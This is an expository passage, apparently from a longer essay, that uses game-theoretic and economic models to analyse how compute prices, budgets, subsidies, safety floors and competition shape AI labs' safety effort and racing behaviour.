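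According to Modeling Cooperation, competition often strengthens risk compensation because each company can use the new margin of safety to get ahead of its rivals. But the group considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. In its model, risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins. The formula above meets the first condition, so the rising risk in the table is best read as an extreme case. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, risk compensation can also weaken or reverse the benefit of safer technology.

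Most of the evidence comes from people protecting their own bodies. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Hedlund's 2000 review, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found the effect in some settings but not others. The effect depends on whether people can see the safety measure, how effective they think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behavior, and how much control they have. An AI developer that knows its own safety methods and competes for customers plausibly meets all four conditions, but nobody can infer the size of its response from studies of drivers.

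### When compute becomes more expensive

Now let the developer choose both efforts and pay a price c for each unit of compute. Suppose its payoff is

8 × x^(1/4) × y^(1/4) − c(x + y).

The cross partial is positive, so the payoff is supermodular. A higher price makes each unit of either effort less attractive, so neither effort can rise. At the optimum, the gain from a little more capability equals its price, which gives 2x^(−3/4)y^(1/4) = c. Safety has the same condition with x and y exchanged, so the developer chooses x = y = 4/c². Doubling the price from 1 to 2 cuts both efforts from 4 to 1.

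If safety effort had stayed at 4, the direct effect would have lowered capability only to about 1.6. But the smaller prize makes safety less worthwhile, and the lower safety then makes capability less worthwhile, until both reach 1. In this example, expensive compute therefore reduces safety work as well as capability.

Different combinations of prize and risk can produce the same payoff, so the payoff formula does not determine what happens to the risk. In every row of the next table, the prize multiplied by the chance of no disaster is 8x^(1/4)y^(1/4), so the developer makes the same choices.

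| Prize | Chance of no disaster (at most 1) | Risk at price 1 | Risk at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16x^(1/4) | ½y^(1/4) | 29% | 50% |
| 16x^(1/2) | ½(y/x)^(1/4) | 50% | 50% |
| 16x^(3/4) | ½y^(1/4)/x^(1/2) | 65% | 50% |

In the top row, capability adds no danger, so less safety effort means more risk. In the bottom row, capability adds so much danger that risk falls even though the developer does only a quarter as much safety work. An outsider who saw the developer's spending at every price still could not tell which row applied.

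### A fixed stock of compute

A developer often can't buy more compute at short notice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides all of a given stock among capability, safety and customers. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". OpenAI had earlier also pledged a share of a given stock, promising to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 on aligning superintelligence, over four years.

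If we ignore customers for now and assume the developer owns 8 units of compute, every unit that goes to safety has to come from capability. The two efforts are still complements in the payoff, but the developer can no longer raise both, and a policy can have the opposite effect from before. To the payoff from the example, we now add a subsidy of half a unit of money for each unit of compute spent on capability.

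| | No subsidy | Subsidy, compute bought at price 1 | Subsidy, compute fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability effort | 4 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Safety effort | 4 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

If the developer can buy compute, a subsidy for capability raises its safety effort, because it has more to protect. If its compute is fixed, the same subsidy draws compute away from safety. When capability adds no danger, as in the top row of the earlier table, the subsidy lowers the risk from 29 to 23 percent if compute can be bought and raises it to 34 percent if compute is fixed. Models with fixed and purchased compute can therefore give different results even when the developer has the same goals in both. The assumption of fixed resources also matters for whole industries. As Gan notes, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a fixed pool of resources shifts toward speed when the industry is more fragmented.

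The trade-off loosens when the model also includes compute used to serve customers. If a lab takes safety compute from customers, capability arrives on the same dates as before. If it takes the compute from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays the services that a finished system would provide. Gan compares the two sources by how much customer service is lost for each reduction in hazard. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers loses less service if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of compute once the capability race is over. Below that share, taking it from capability research loses less. Taking safety compute from customers, and taking more of it early on, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent in that scenario. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional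 percentage point.

### What happens when the budget grows

Suppose the fixed stock of compute grows from 8 units to 10. The standard theorem doesn't show that both efforts rise, because a budget set is not a lattice. With 8 units, the developer can choose (6, 2) or (2, 6), but a lattice containing both would also contain (6, 6), which takes 12 units. The larger budget set also isn't higher than the smaller one in the strong set order. That would require the larger set to contain (7, 8), the componentwise maximum of (7, 1) from the smaller set and (2, 8) from the larger one, but (7, 8) takes 15 units.

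In *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, Quah solves this by comparing different groups of options. The usual method treats two options as opposite corners of a rectangle, whose top corner may exceed the budget. Quah slides the other two corners down or up until they are within the budget, which turns the rectangle into a parallelogram.

Suppose a developer chose 6 units of capability and 2 of safety when it had 8, but 4 of capability and 6 of safety when it had 10. Capability would then have fallen as the budget grew. Quah's parallelogram adds the options (4, 4), which was affordable with 8 units, and (6, 4), which is affordable with 10. Since the developer preferred (6, 2) to (4, 4), it found it worthwhile to move two units from safety to capability. From (4, 6), the same move leads to (6, 4). It is at least as attractive there for two reasons:

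- The developer has more safety effort to begin with, so extra capability is worth more (supermodularity).
- It gives up its fifth and sixth units of safety instead of its third and fourth, and these are worth less (diminishing returns to safety).

The developer therefore can't strictly prefer (4, 6) to (6, 4). The same argument applies to safety if the two efforts are exchanged, and it then requires diminishing returns to capability. If the payoff is supermodular and each effort has diminishing returns, a larger budget never reduces either effort. In the example with fourth roots, the developer raises each effort from 4 units to 5. Quah shows that the result also holds for budgets where each extra unit costs more than the last, which suits a developer that faces rising prices for scarce chips.

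Diminishing returns to capability may be a strong assumption in AI, where better models help to build the next ones. Suppose instead that the payoff is 3√y + x²/8, where x is compute spent on capability and y is compute spent on safety. Each extra unit of capability is then worth more than the last. With 4 units of compute, the developer puts everything into safety. With 10, it puts about 9.6 into capability and 0.4 into safety. The larger budget almost eliminates safety work even though the payoff is supermodular, since neither effort affects the marginal value of the other.

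Even where Quah's result holds, risk can rise as safety effort increases. Raising both capability and safety from 4 to 5 units lowers the risk from 29 to 25 percent if capability adds no danger, but raises it from 65 to 67 percent in the case where capability adds the most danger.

### Compute prices in a race

Several developers who buy compute and compete for a prize face the same issue. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each developer a performance level p, which grows with the compute x it spends on performance, and a safety level s, which grows with its safety compute y but may fall as performance rises:

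p = Bx^β and s = Ay^α p^(−θ).

The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), so s is the odds that it avoids one. Its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner receives 1 if nobody causes a disaster, every developer loses d if anyone does, and each developer pays for the compute it uses.

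Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a computer to find each developer's best response to the others repeatedly until the choices stopped changing. They then checked their claims at many combinations of parameters, so the claims are regularities in the model's behavior rather than theorems.

If the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θβ > α. Suppose the higher price leads every developer to halve both kinds of compute. Less safety compute divides s, the odds of safety, by 2^α, while lower performance multiplies it by 2^(θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the odds rise by about 41 percent if θ = 2 and fall by about 16 percent if θ = 0.5. The three rows of the earlier risk table follow the same pattern.

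Researchers know little about which case applies to real systems. Jensen and colleagues point to experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. However, those experiments concern everyday harmlessness, not disasters. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a tax on compute would help.

A subsidy for one developer changes the competition as well as the cost of compute. A large enough subsidy makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favored developer gets so far ahead that nobody can compete with it, and it can spend its subsidized compute on safety. But a moderate subsidy can raise the chance of disaster unless θ is low. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If the leader gained from extra performance even without rivals, it would have a reason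 to keep improving performance.

Suppose only a modest subsidy is possible and one developer gets more performance from the same compute. If safety gets much harder as performance rises (high θ), subsidizing this stronger developer is better than subsidizing the weaker one, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on the stronger developer to cut corners on safety. At very high θ, though, giving no subsidy is better still. If θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker developer is better, because a wider gap would push it to neglect safety.

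Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the developer who worries more about safety reliably reduces risk only when the rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs about how easy safety is are closer, it can be safer to subsidize the less worried developer. The same is often true when the two disagree about how bad a disaster would be. This is because the less worried developer cuts safety to keep up with a subsidized rival, while the more worried one reacts less. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

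### Safety floors for different developers of the same product

A regulator could also require a minimum level of safety directly, but whether this helps depends on who has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals or law firms. The company first chooses the AI's performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both, and the company and the specialist share the revenue.

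In the basic example, the two companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in 1 unit of revenue, and adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Performance works the same way and doesn't interact with safety. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875 from safety after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have at least 0.4 units of safety. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule still changes the producer's choice, because the producer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.4 units. The producer's half of the revenue is then 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it had before, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist's earnings from safety drop to 0.04, but it stays in business because it still earns money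 from performance. The product ends up less safe than before, even though the specialist's safety effort has risen from 0.25 to 0.4.

The same calculation gives this result for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. More generally, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires if costs are quadratic, both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation, and the two kinds of investment don't raise each other's costs too much. A floor on the producer alone doesn't backfire, and floors on both can benefit both companies. If the producer must supply at least 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25 from safety. Neither would have invested that much voluntarily, because each would have gained by relying on the other's investment instead.

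Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion for a market with one provider and several competing firms that use its model. The firms still invest less in safety when the provider invests more, but never by enough to reduce total safety. A floor on the firms' safety investment has no effect if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A higher floor raises safety unless it is so strict that firms leave the market.

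The difference probably comes from how the companies share the gains. Laufer and colleagues' producer does not pay for the extra work that it leaves to the specialist. Weak floors still backfired when they let the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue, but that negotiation took place before either company had invested. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. A less safe model leaves the firms with higher costs, so they will pay less for it, and the provider bears part of the cost. The provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic or unqualified advice, which hurt the firm that uses the AI. It leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people who take no part in the negotiation.

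## A race with running research costs, where each lab speeds up when its rivals do

In Laufer and colleagues' model, one company does less safety work when the other does more. Labs that compete for a single prize can instead increase their effort when their rivals do. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, modeled firms racing to innovate and found that each firm spends more on research when its rivals are more likely to succeed.

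Each lab chooses h, its yearly hazard rate, here for success instead of disaster. At a rate of 2, a lab working alone would wait six months on average. The first lab to succeed wins a prize V and the others get nothing. Research has a running cost, which every lab pays until someone succeeds. (A lab that had to pay for all its research at the start could respond quite differently.)

Suppose a rate of h costs h² a year, so that doubling the speed quadruples the cost. If a is the sum of the rivals' rates and r is the discount rate, then

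payoff = (Vh − h²) / (a + h + r).

The numerator is what the lab expects to gain per year while the race lasts. The race ends at rate a + h and later gains are discounted at rate r, so dividing by a + h + r gives the expected discounted total over a race of unknown length. Lee and Wilde also include a fixed cost of entry, but it doesn't affect the best speed for a lab that has entered.

As in Gan's model, it helps to take logarithms. The logarithm of the payoff is ln(Vh − h²) − ln(a + h + r), and only the second term contains both the lab's rate and its rivals'. The cross partial is therefore 1/(a + h + r)², which is always positive, so the rates are strategic complements. The original payoff doesn't have increasing differences. With V = 10 and r = 0.1, raising its rate from 0 to 1 adds 8.2 to a lab's payoff if it has no rivals, but only 4.3 if a rival has a rate of 1. As in the slump example,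 increasing differences in the logarithm are enough to predict that each lab speeds up when its rivals do.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response:

h = −(a + r) + √((a + r)² + V(a + r)).

A lab without rivals chooses a rate of 0.90. If its rivals' rates add up to 1, it chooses 2.39, and if they add up to 3, it chooses 3.27. However fast its rivals are, the lab never chooses a rate above 5, which is half the prize.

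### Why a faster rival makes speed more worthwhile

Rewriting the same condition as 2h = V − payoff shows why a lab works harder for a prize it is less likely to win. The left side is the marginal cost of speed. The right side is the gain from succeeding now, since the lab would win the prize V but give up the payoff it expects from staying in the race. Faster rivals lower that payoff, so the lab has less to lose by ending the race and speeds up.

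The value of staying in the race is constant because, as Doraszelski (2003) explains, the knowledge that firms have built up has no effect on their current research in models of this kind. A lab that has worked for three years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, so neither can be ahead. This assumption describes AI development poorly, since researchers build on earlier models, and it also gives labs no reason to change speed over time.

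The result can reverse if losers can copy the winner. Doraszelski (2008) compares the value of continuing the race with the benefit of imitation. If continuing is worth more, a rival's success leaves the lab worse off, and the rates are complements. If imitation is worth more, the lab gains when a rival finishes soon, so a faster rival makes waiting more attractive and the rates become substitutes. In the example, a lab without rivals expects to earn 8.19. If copying the winner were worth 9, adding a rival with a rate of 1 would lower the lab's best rate from 0.90 to 0.69. The rates are therefore less likely to be complements where a slower lab can cheaply reproduce a leader's model.

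### The highest and lowest equilibria

Lee and Wilde's race is one of many games with strategic complements. In a supermodular game, each player's own choices complement one another, and all players' choices are strategic complements. Topkis introduced these games in 1979, Xavier Vives developed the theory during the 1980s, and Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended it to many more games and to players who learn. Their examples include an arms race in which falling further behind hurts a country more the further behind it already is. They also include a patent race that isn't supermodular in its original form but becomes so when they take logarithms.

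Two of their theorems matter most here:

- A supermodular game has a highest equilibrium, in which every player's choice is at least as high as in any other equilibrium, and a lowest one. Economists call these the extremal equilibria.
- If a policy makes higher choices more worthwhile for every player, neither extremal equilibrium can fall. If it makes them less worthwhile, neither can rise.

The race with two labs illustrates the argument for the first theorem. If both labs start at a rate of 5, the most that could ever be worthwhile, each lab's best response is 3.68. The best response to that is 3.44, and the next is 3.38. The sequence can only go down, because each lab slows when its rival does. It can't pass below an equilibrium, because a lab never chooses less than its own equilibrium rate when its rival is at or above the rival's. The sequence therefore converges to the highest equilibrium.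 If both labs start at zero, their rates rise to 0.90, 2.32, 3.06 and 3.29, and converge to the lowest equilibrium.

In this race, both sequences end at 3.37, so there is only one equilibrium. When best responses jump, as in the earlier release-date example, Milgrom and Roberts rely on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Under this theorem, a rule that never reverses the order of its inputs leaves at least one point unchanged if the possible points form a complete lattice.

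The second theorem follows from running the procedure twice from the same starting point, with and without the policy. Suppose the policy lowers every best response. Each step with the policy is no higher than the same step without it, so the sequence with the policy also stops at a point no higher than the other. The argument doesn't depend on the exact formula for the cost of research.

These results are useful even if labs don't work out the equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts show that if players learn from one another's past choices in almost any sensible way, their choices end up between the lowest and highest equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, their choices converge to it.

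Both labs would do better if they both went slower. Each expects to earn 3.27 at a rate of 3.37, but would expect 4.34 if both chose 0.66. Because a rival's speed always hurts a lab in this model, when a race of this kind has several equilibria, every lab does best in the slowest one. Each lab also speeds up when it has more competitors, as Lee and Wilde found. With three labs, each chooses a rate of 4.01, and with five, each chooses 4.45.

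### How responses enlarge the effect of a policy

Suppose a tax reduces the prize from 10 to 8. If each lab expected its rival to stay at 3.37, it would cut its own rate to 2.84, a direct effect of 0.53. But the rival slows down too, and the best response to 2.84 is 2.73. Further responses lower the rate to 2.71 and then 2.70, where it settles. The full reduction is 0.67, about a quarter more than the direct effect.

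Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives the general formula for a small change when all players are alike:

full effect = direct effect / (1 − slope of the best response).

The slope in this race is about 0.24, so the formula multiplies the effect of a small tax by 1.3. A slope of 0.8 would multiply the effect by 5. Estimating the size of a policy's effect therefore requires knowing how strongly developers respond to each other, which may differ a lot between developers. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) describes a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms adjusted their prices strongly in response to competitors' prices, while small firms did not respond at all.

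The tax slows both labs, but it could still raise the risk of disaster. Suppose outsiders bear all the harm, so the risk doesn't change the labs' choices. If the danger comes from haste, and the winner's system causes a disaster with a probability equal to 5 percent times the winner's rate, the tax lowers the risk from 16.8 to 13.5 percent. If the danger comes from models already in use, at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year until the race ends, the tax raises the risk from 6.9 to 8.5 percent because it prolongs the race.

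### When the labs share in the disaster

Lee and Wilde's model has no disaster, but we can add one that also hurts the labs. Suppose the first success costs every lab an expected amount L, no matter who achieves it or how fast. The rates are still strategic complements. The best response is now

h = −(a + r) + √((a + r)² + V(a + r) − Lr),

or zero if this is negative.

The loss has little effect on a lab whose rival is racing. If L is 10, as large as the prize, a lab without rivals does no research, but two labs can still race at 3.27 each, almost as fast as they would without any disaster. A lab that stopped would avoid very little of the loss, because its rival would soon cause the same disaster.

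With L = 40, the best response is roughly S-shaped. It stays at zero while the rival's rate is below 0.3, then rises steeply and flattens out. Vives uses such a curve to show how a game can have three equilibria. The next table gives the rate both labs choose in each equilibrium of the race.

| Prize | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.34 | 2.92 |
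| 8 | 0 | 0.51 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 0 | none | 0 |

A smaller prize never raises the lowest or highest equilibrium, as the theorem implies. However, cutting the prize from 10 to 8 raises the middle equilibrium from 0.34 to 0.51. The best response has a slope of about 6 there, which makes the denominator in Vives's formula negative and reverses the sign of the effect.

This prediction is misleading. Suppose both labs are at 0.34 when the prize falls to 8. Each lab's best response to a rival at 0.34 is now zero, so both stop instead of moving toward 0.51. Federico Echenique proved a general version of this in *Comparative Statics by Adaptative Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*. When a change makes higher choices more attractive, the learning process that follows leads players to higher choices. An equilibrium that moves the other way must therefore be unstable, meaning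 that players would leave it after a small disturbance. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, adds a partial converse that, under further conditions, predictions that move in the expected direction select stable equilibria.

The middle equilibrium acts as a tipping point. With a prize of 10, labs that start a little above 0.34 speed up until they reach 2.92, and labs that start a little below it slow down until they stop. Raising the tipping point to 0.51 makes it easier to avoid a race, because the labs then stop from a wider range of starting points.

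A prize below about 6.5 removes the racing equilibrium. If the prize falls from 10 to 6 and the labs keep responding to each other's latest rate, their rates fall from 2.92 to zero in eight rounds. The rates then stay at zero even if the prize returns to 10. If the prize returns to 10 while both rates are still above 0.34, they climb back to 2.92. A temporary policy can therefore have a permanent effect in this model, but only if it lasts long enough.

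Cutting the prize from 10 to 8 slows racing labs by more than a quarter, but one of them still succeeds eventually, and success is just as dangerous as before. The cut therefore delays any disaster without making it less likely, unless somebody uses the extra time to improve safety. The risk disappears only if the labs move to the equilibrium with no research.

### Two countries choosing between racing and restraint

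Many models of AI races offer each side only two choices. These choices are strategic complements if a player gains more from racing when its rival races than when its rival holds back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger.

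A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating when its rival is cautious. The c drops out when the rival is accelerating, because the rival has already created the danger, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating is therefore worth exactly c more when the rival does it too, which makes the choices strategic complements for any values of the other parameters.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries accelerate if c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), even though they might prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one however large c becomes, because c cancels out once the rival is racing. Convincing both governments that AGI is more dangerous can therefore make mutual restraint possible without ruling out a race. For the same reason, one country's restraint does not improve safety in this model unless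 the other follows.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. In their model, a country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. A country that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe has a payoff of 1, and each country suffers damage C if there is a catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all version, losing without a catastrophe has a payoff of 0.

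The next table gives the gain from racing instead of holding back. For Abraham and colleagues' model, it uses the illustrative values A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. For Roussel and colleagues' model, it assumes that the winner takes all and uses C = 2 and their lower level of technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). In the last two rows, the leader is ahead by 0.2 on that model's capability scale.

| Case | Gain if the rival holds back | Gain if the rival races |
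|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal countries | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Roussel and colleagues, leader | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Roussel and colleagues, laggard | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In both models, when the countries are equal, a country gains more from racing if its rival races. With these numbers, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium in the moratorium model once C exceeds about 1.6, and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium once C exceeds about 8.9. In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large C is. In the moratorium model, a country that pauses alone has some chance of winning safely, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth the smaller chance of winning.

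The laggard's row has the opposite pattern. A country that is well behind gains more from racing when the leader pauses, because it then has a realistic chance of overtaking. At this value of C it races in either case, so the difference doesn't affect its choice. But because the two countries' incentives respond in opposite directions to a rival's racing, the theorems for supermodular games no longer apply to the game as a whole.

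There is again a tipping point between the two stable outcomes, this time in how likely each country thinks its rival is to race. In Abraham and colleagues' model with c = 2, a country is indifferent between racing and holding back if it thinks its rival will race with a probability of 40 percent. If each country races with that probability, neither gains by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. Raising c to 3 moves the tipping point to 60 percent, which means that a country can be more suspicious of its rival and still hold back. It doesn't mean that greater danger leads to more racing, because Echenique and Aaron Edlin show in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complements Are Unstable* that learning leads players away from equilibria of this kind. In the moratorium example with equal countries, the tipping point is only about 21 percent, so fairly mild suspicion is enough to start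 a race. This supports Abraham and colleagues' emphasis on ways for countries to verify each other's restraint.

Their result depends on the assumption that one racing country creates all the danger. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one. With these payoffs, the choices remain complements only if the second racer lowers each country's payoff by less than the first does. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 1 when one country races and by 2.5 when both do. A country then gains 0.2 by racing if its rival is cautious but loses 0.3 if its rival races. The choices become substitutes, and in equilibrium one country races while the other holds back.

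Profits earned before AGI arrives can also reverse the result. In another version of the model, each country keeps to one pace over many rounds and earns a return in each round that ends without AGI. Suppose each earns 3 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns 3.5 and its rival earns 2. Accelerating then adds 0.5 a round against a cautious rival and nothing against a racing one. With c = 2, the choices are complements if the chance of AGI in each round is above 20 percent and substitutes if it is below.

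In all these comparisons "more" means more racing, and that choice of ordering matters. Echenique (2001) proves in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* that every game with several equilibria has strategic complements under some ordering of the choices. Almost every game with two players and two choices either has them under some ordering or has no equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice. Calling an AI race a game of strategic complements, without specifying the ordering, therefore predicts very little. It is more useful to claim that racing by one side makes racing by the other more worthwhile, but this depends on assumptions about danger, imitation and interim profits that a modeler has to defend.

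## The same race with research paid for at the start

Lee and Wilde were reworking an earlier model, which Loury (1979) presented in *Market Structure and Innovation*. In Loury's race, a lab pays for all its research at the start, as it might by building a data center, and gets no refund if a rival wins early. With the same prize V, discount rate r, rivals' total rate a and cost h², the payoff becomes

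payoff = Vh / (a + h + r) − h².

At the best rate, a little more speed gains exactly what it costs:

V(a + r) / (a + h + r)² = 2h.

When a rises, the left side changes at the rate V(h − a − r)/(a + h + r)³, which is positive only if h > a + r. A lab's best response therefore rises with its rivals' total rate when its own rate exceeds theirs plus the discount rate, and falls otherwise. The next table uses V = 10 and r = 0.1, as before.

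| Rivals' total rate | Best response, cost paid at the start | Best response, running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.15 |

The last two columns can be compared for the direction of change but not for levels, because h² is a total cost in one and a yearly cost in the other. When the rivals' rate rises from 1 to 2, a lab with running costs speeds up, while a lab that pays at the start slows down. With costs paid at the start, the best response peaks when the rivals' rate is about 1.02.

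### Why the timing of the cost matters

The left side of the condition is the product of two terms. The first, V(a + r)/(a + h + r), is the gain from succeeding now, which is the prize minus the winnings the lab already expected. The second, 1/(a + h + r), is the expected length of the race in discounted years. A faster rival raises the first term, as it does with running costs, but it also shortens the race, so the lab gets less use from the research capacity it has bought.

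When a lab has a rate of 1.12 and its rival's rate rises from 1 to 2, a success adds 6.53 instead of 4.96, but the race lasts 0.31 years instead of 0.45. The product of the two falls from 2.24 to 2.03, and the lab would have done better with less capacity.

With running costs, a shorter race also saves money. Extra speed costs 2h a year for as long as the race lasts, so the length of the race appears on both sides of the condition and cancels. This leaves only the first effect, which always favors more speed.

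Real labs presumably pay in both ways, since they can't return a data center but can stop renting compute. Suppose a lab pays a fraction of h² at the start and the remaining fraction each year. With two equal labs, the rates are complements near the equilibrium if running costs make up more than about 14 percent of each lab's expected spending. With three equal labs, the threshold is about 67 percent, because each lab's rate is then much further below its rivals' total. Saying which case applies would therefore take fairly detailed knowledge of the labs' accounts.

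### Adding more labs

At any equilibrium in which n identical labs choose the same rate, a is n − 1 times h, so h is below a + r when there are two or more labs. As Loury found, the best response therefore slopes downward there and each lab does less research when there are more labs, whereas Lee and Wilde found that each lab does more.

As in the race with running costs, we assume that the winner's system causes a disaster with a probability of 5 percent times the winner's rate, and that outsiders bear all the harm.

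| Number of labs | Each lab's rate, cost paid at the start | Each lab's rate, running cost | Risk, cost paid at the start | Risk, running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 3.37 | 5.6% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 1.05 | 4.01 | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.45 | 4.4% | 22.2% |

An extra lab makes the winner more careful in one column and less careful in the other, so an argument for or against merging AI labs that uses this model depends on an assumption about when labs pay for research.

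If the danger comes instead from models already in use, adding labs lowers the risk in both versions because the race ends sooner. In Loury's race, each lab does less when there are more labs, but the first success still comes sooner provided that the existing labs together cut back by less than a newcomer adds. With costs paid at the start, the expected wait falls from 5.4 months with two labs to 2.7 months with five. At a hazard rate of 0.5 a year until the race ends, the risk falls from 18.3 to 10.1 percent. With running costs, the risk falls from 6.9 to 2.2 percent.

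In each version, the labs also research faster than is jointly best. With two labs and costs paid at the start, each expects to earn 3.54 in equilibrium but would expect to earn 4.30 if both chose a rate of 0.47. This overinvestment does not imply that each lab speeds up in response to the other, since in Loury's race each would slow down if the other sped up. By contrast, Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, finds that in a race with running costs, firms research more than is jointly best exactly when their efforts are complements. In one example with no imitation, each firm's effort is 0.167 when 0.085 would be best for the pair. With free and immediate copying, which makes efforts substitutes, each firm chooses 0.073 when 0.129 would be best.

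However, each lab responds only weakly to its rival. With two equal labs, the slope of the best response at the equilibrium is −0.02, compared with 0.24 under running costs. A tax that cuts the prize from 10 to 8 would slow each lab by 0.122 if its rival's speed stayed the same, but the rival also slows, which reduces the effect to 0.118. Under running costs, the rival's response enlarged the effect of the same tax by a quarter.

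### Measuring one lab's speed downward

The theorems for supermodular games require strategic complements, but with two players we can also apply them to substitutes by reversing the sign of one player's choice. If two labs' speeds are substitutes everywhere, we can measure Lab 1's choice by its speed and Lab 2's by its slowness, −h₂. When Lab 1 goes faster, Lab 2 gains more from going slower, and when Lab 2 goes slower, Lab 1 gains more from going faster. The choices measured this way are complements and the game is supermodular, though the labs and their payoffs haven't changed.

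The game has an equilibrium even if best responses jump, as they do when each lab must either build a data center or stay out. Suppose a lab gains 2 if it builds alone and loses 1 if its rival builds too. Then there are exactly two equilibria in which neither lab randomizes, and in each of them one lab builds and the other stays out. On the reversed scale, the equilibrium in which Lab 1 builds is the highest and the one in which Lab 2 builds is the lowest.

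The reversal also yields predictions in which the players move in opposite directions. If a subsidy makes speed more worthwhile for Lab 1 alone, Lab 1 never slows down and Lab 2 never speeds up in either extremal equilibrium. In the two-market example, Firm A likewise sold less in the shared market and Firm B sold more.

The theorem makes no prediction about a tax on both labs. On the reversed scale, Lab 2's choice is measured as slowness, so the tax pushes Lab 1's variable down and Lab 2's up. The tax pushes each lab to slow down, while its rival's slowdown pushes it to speed up. Both labs slow down in the tax example above, but that result comes from the formula, not the theorem. This limits the theorem's use for policy, because many proposed policies would apply to every developer at once.

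With three labs the reversal stops working. If we measure Lab 1 upward and Lab 2 downward, Lab 3 would have to run opposite to both, and there are only two directions. Even existence can fail. Suppose Lab 1 wants to build only if Lab 2 stays out, Lab 2 only if Lab 3 stays out, and Lab 3 only if Lab 1 stays out. If Lab 1 builds, Lab 3 stays out, so Lab 2 builds, and then Lab 1 wants to stay out. If Lab 1 stays out, Lab 3 builds, so Lab 2 stays out, and then Lab 1 wants to build. No set of definite choices is an equilibrium, although no lab ever responds to a rival's building by building more itself. (Loury's race avoids this cycle because each lab responds only to its rivals' total.)

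### Amir's conditions for Cournot competition

So far we have assumed that speeds are substitutes everywhere, which isn't true of Loury's race. Economists have studied when such an assumption holds in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the price P falls as total output rises. Loury's race has the same form. Its payoff is h × P(a + h) − h², where the "price" of a unit of success rate is

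P(X) = V / (X + r)

and X is the total rate of all labs.

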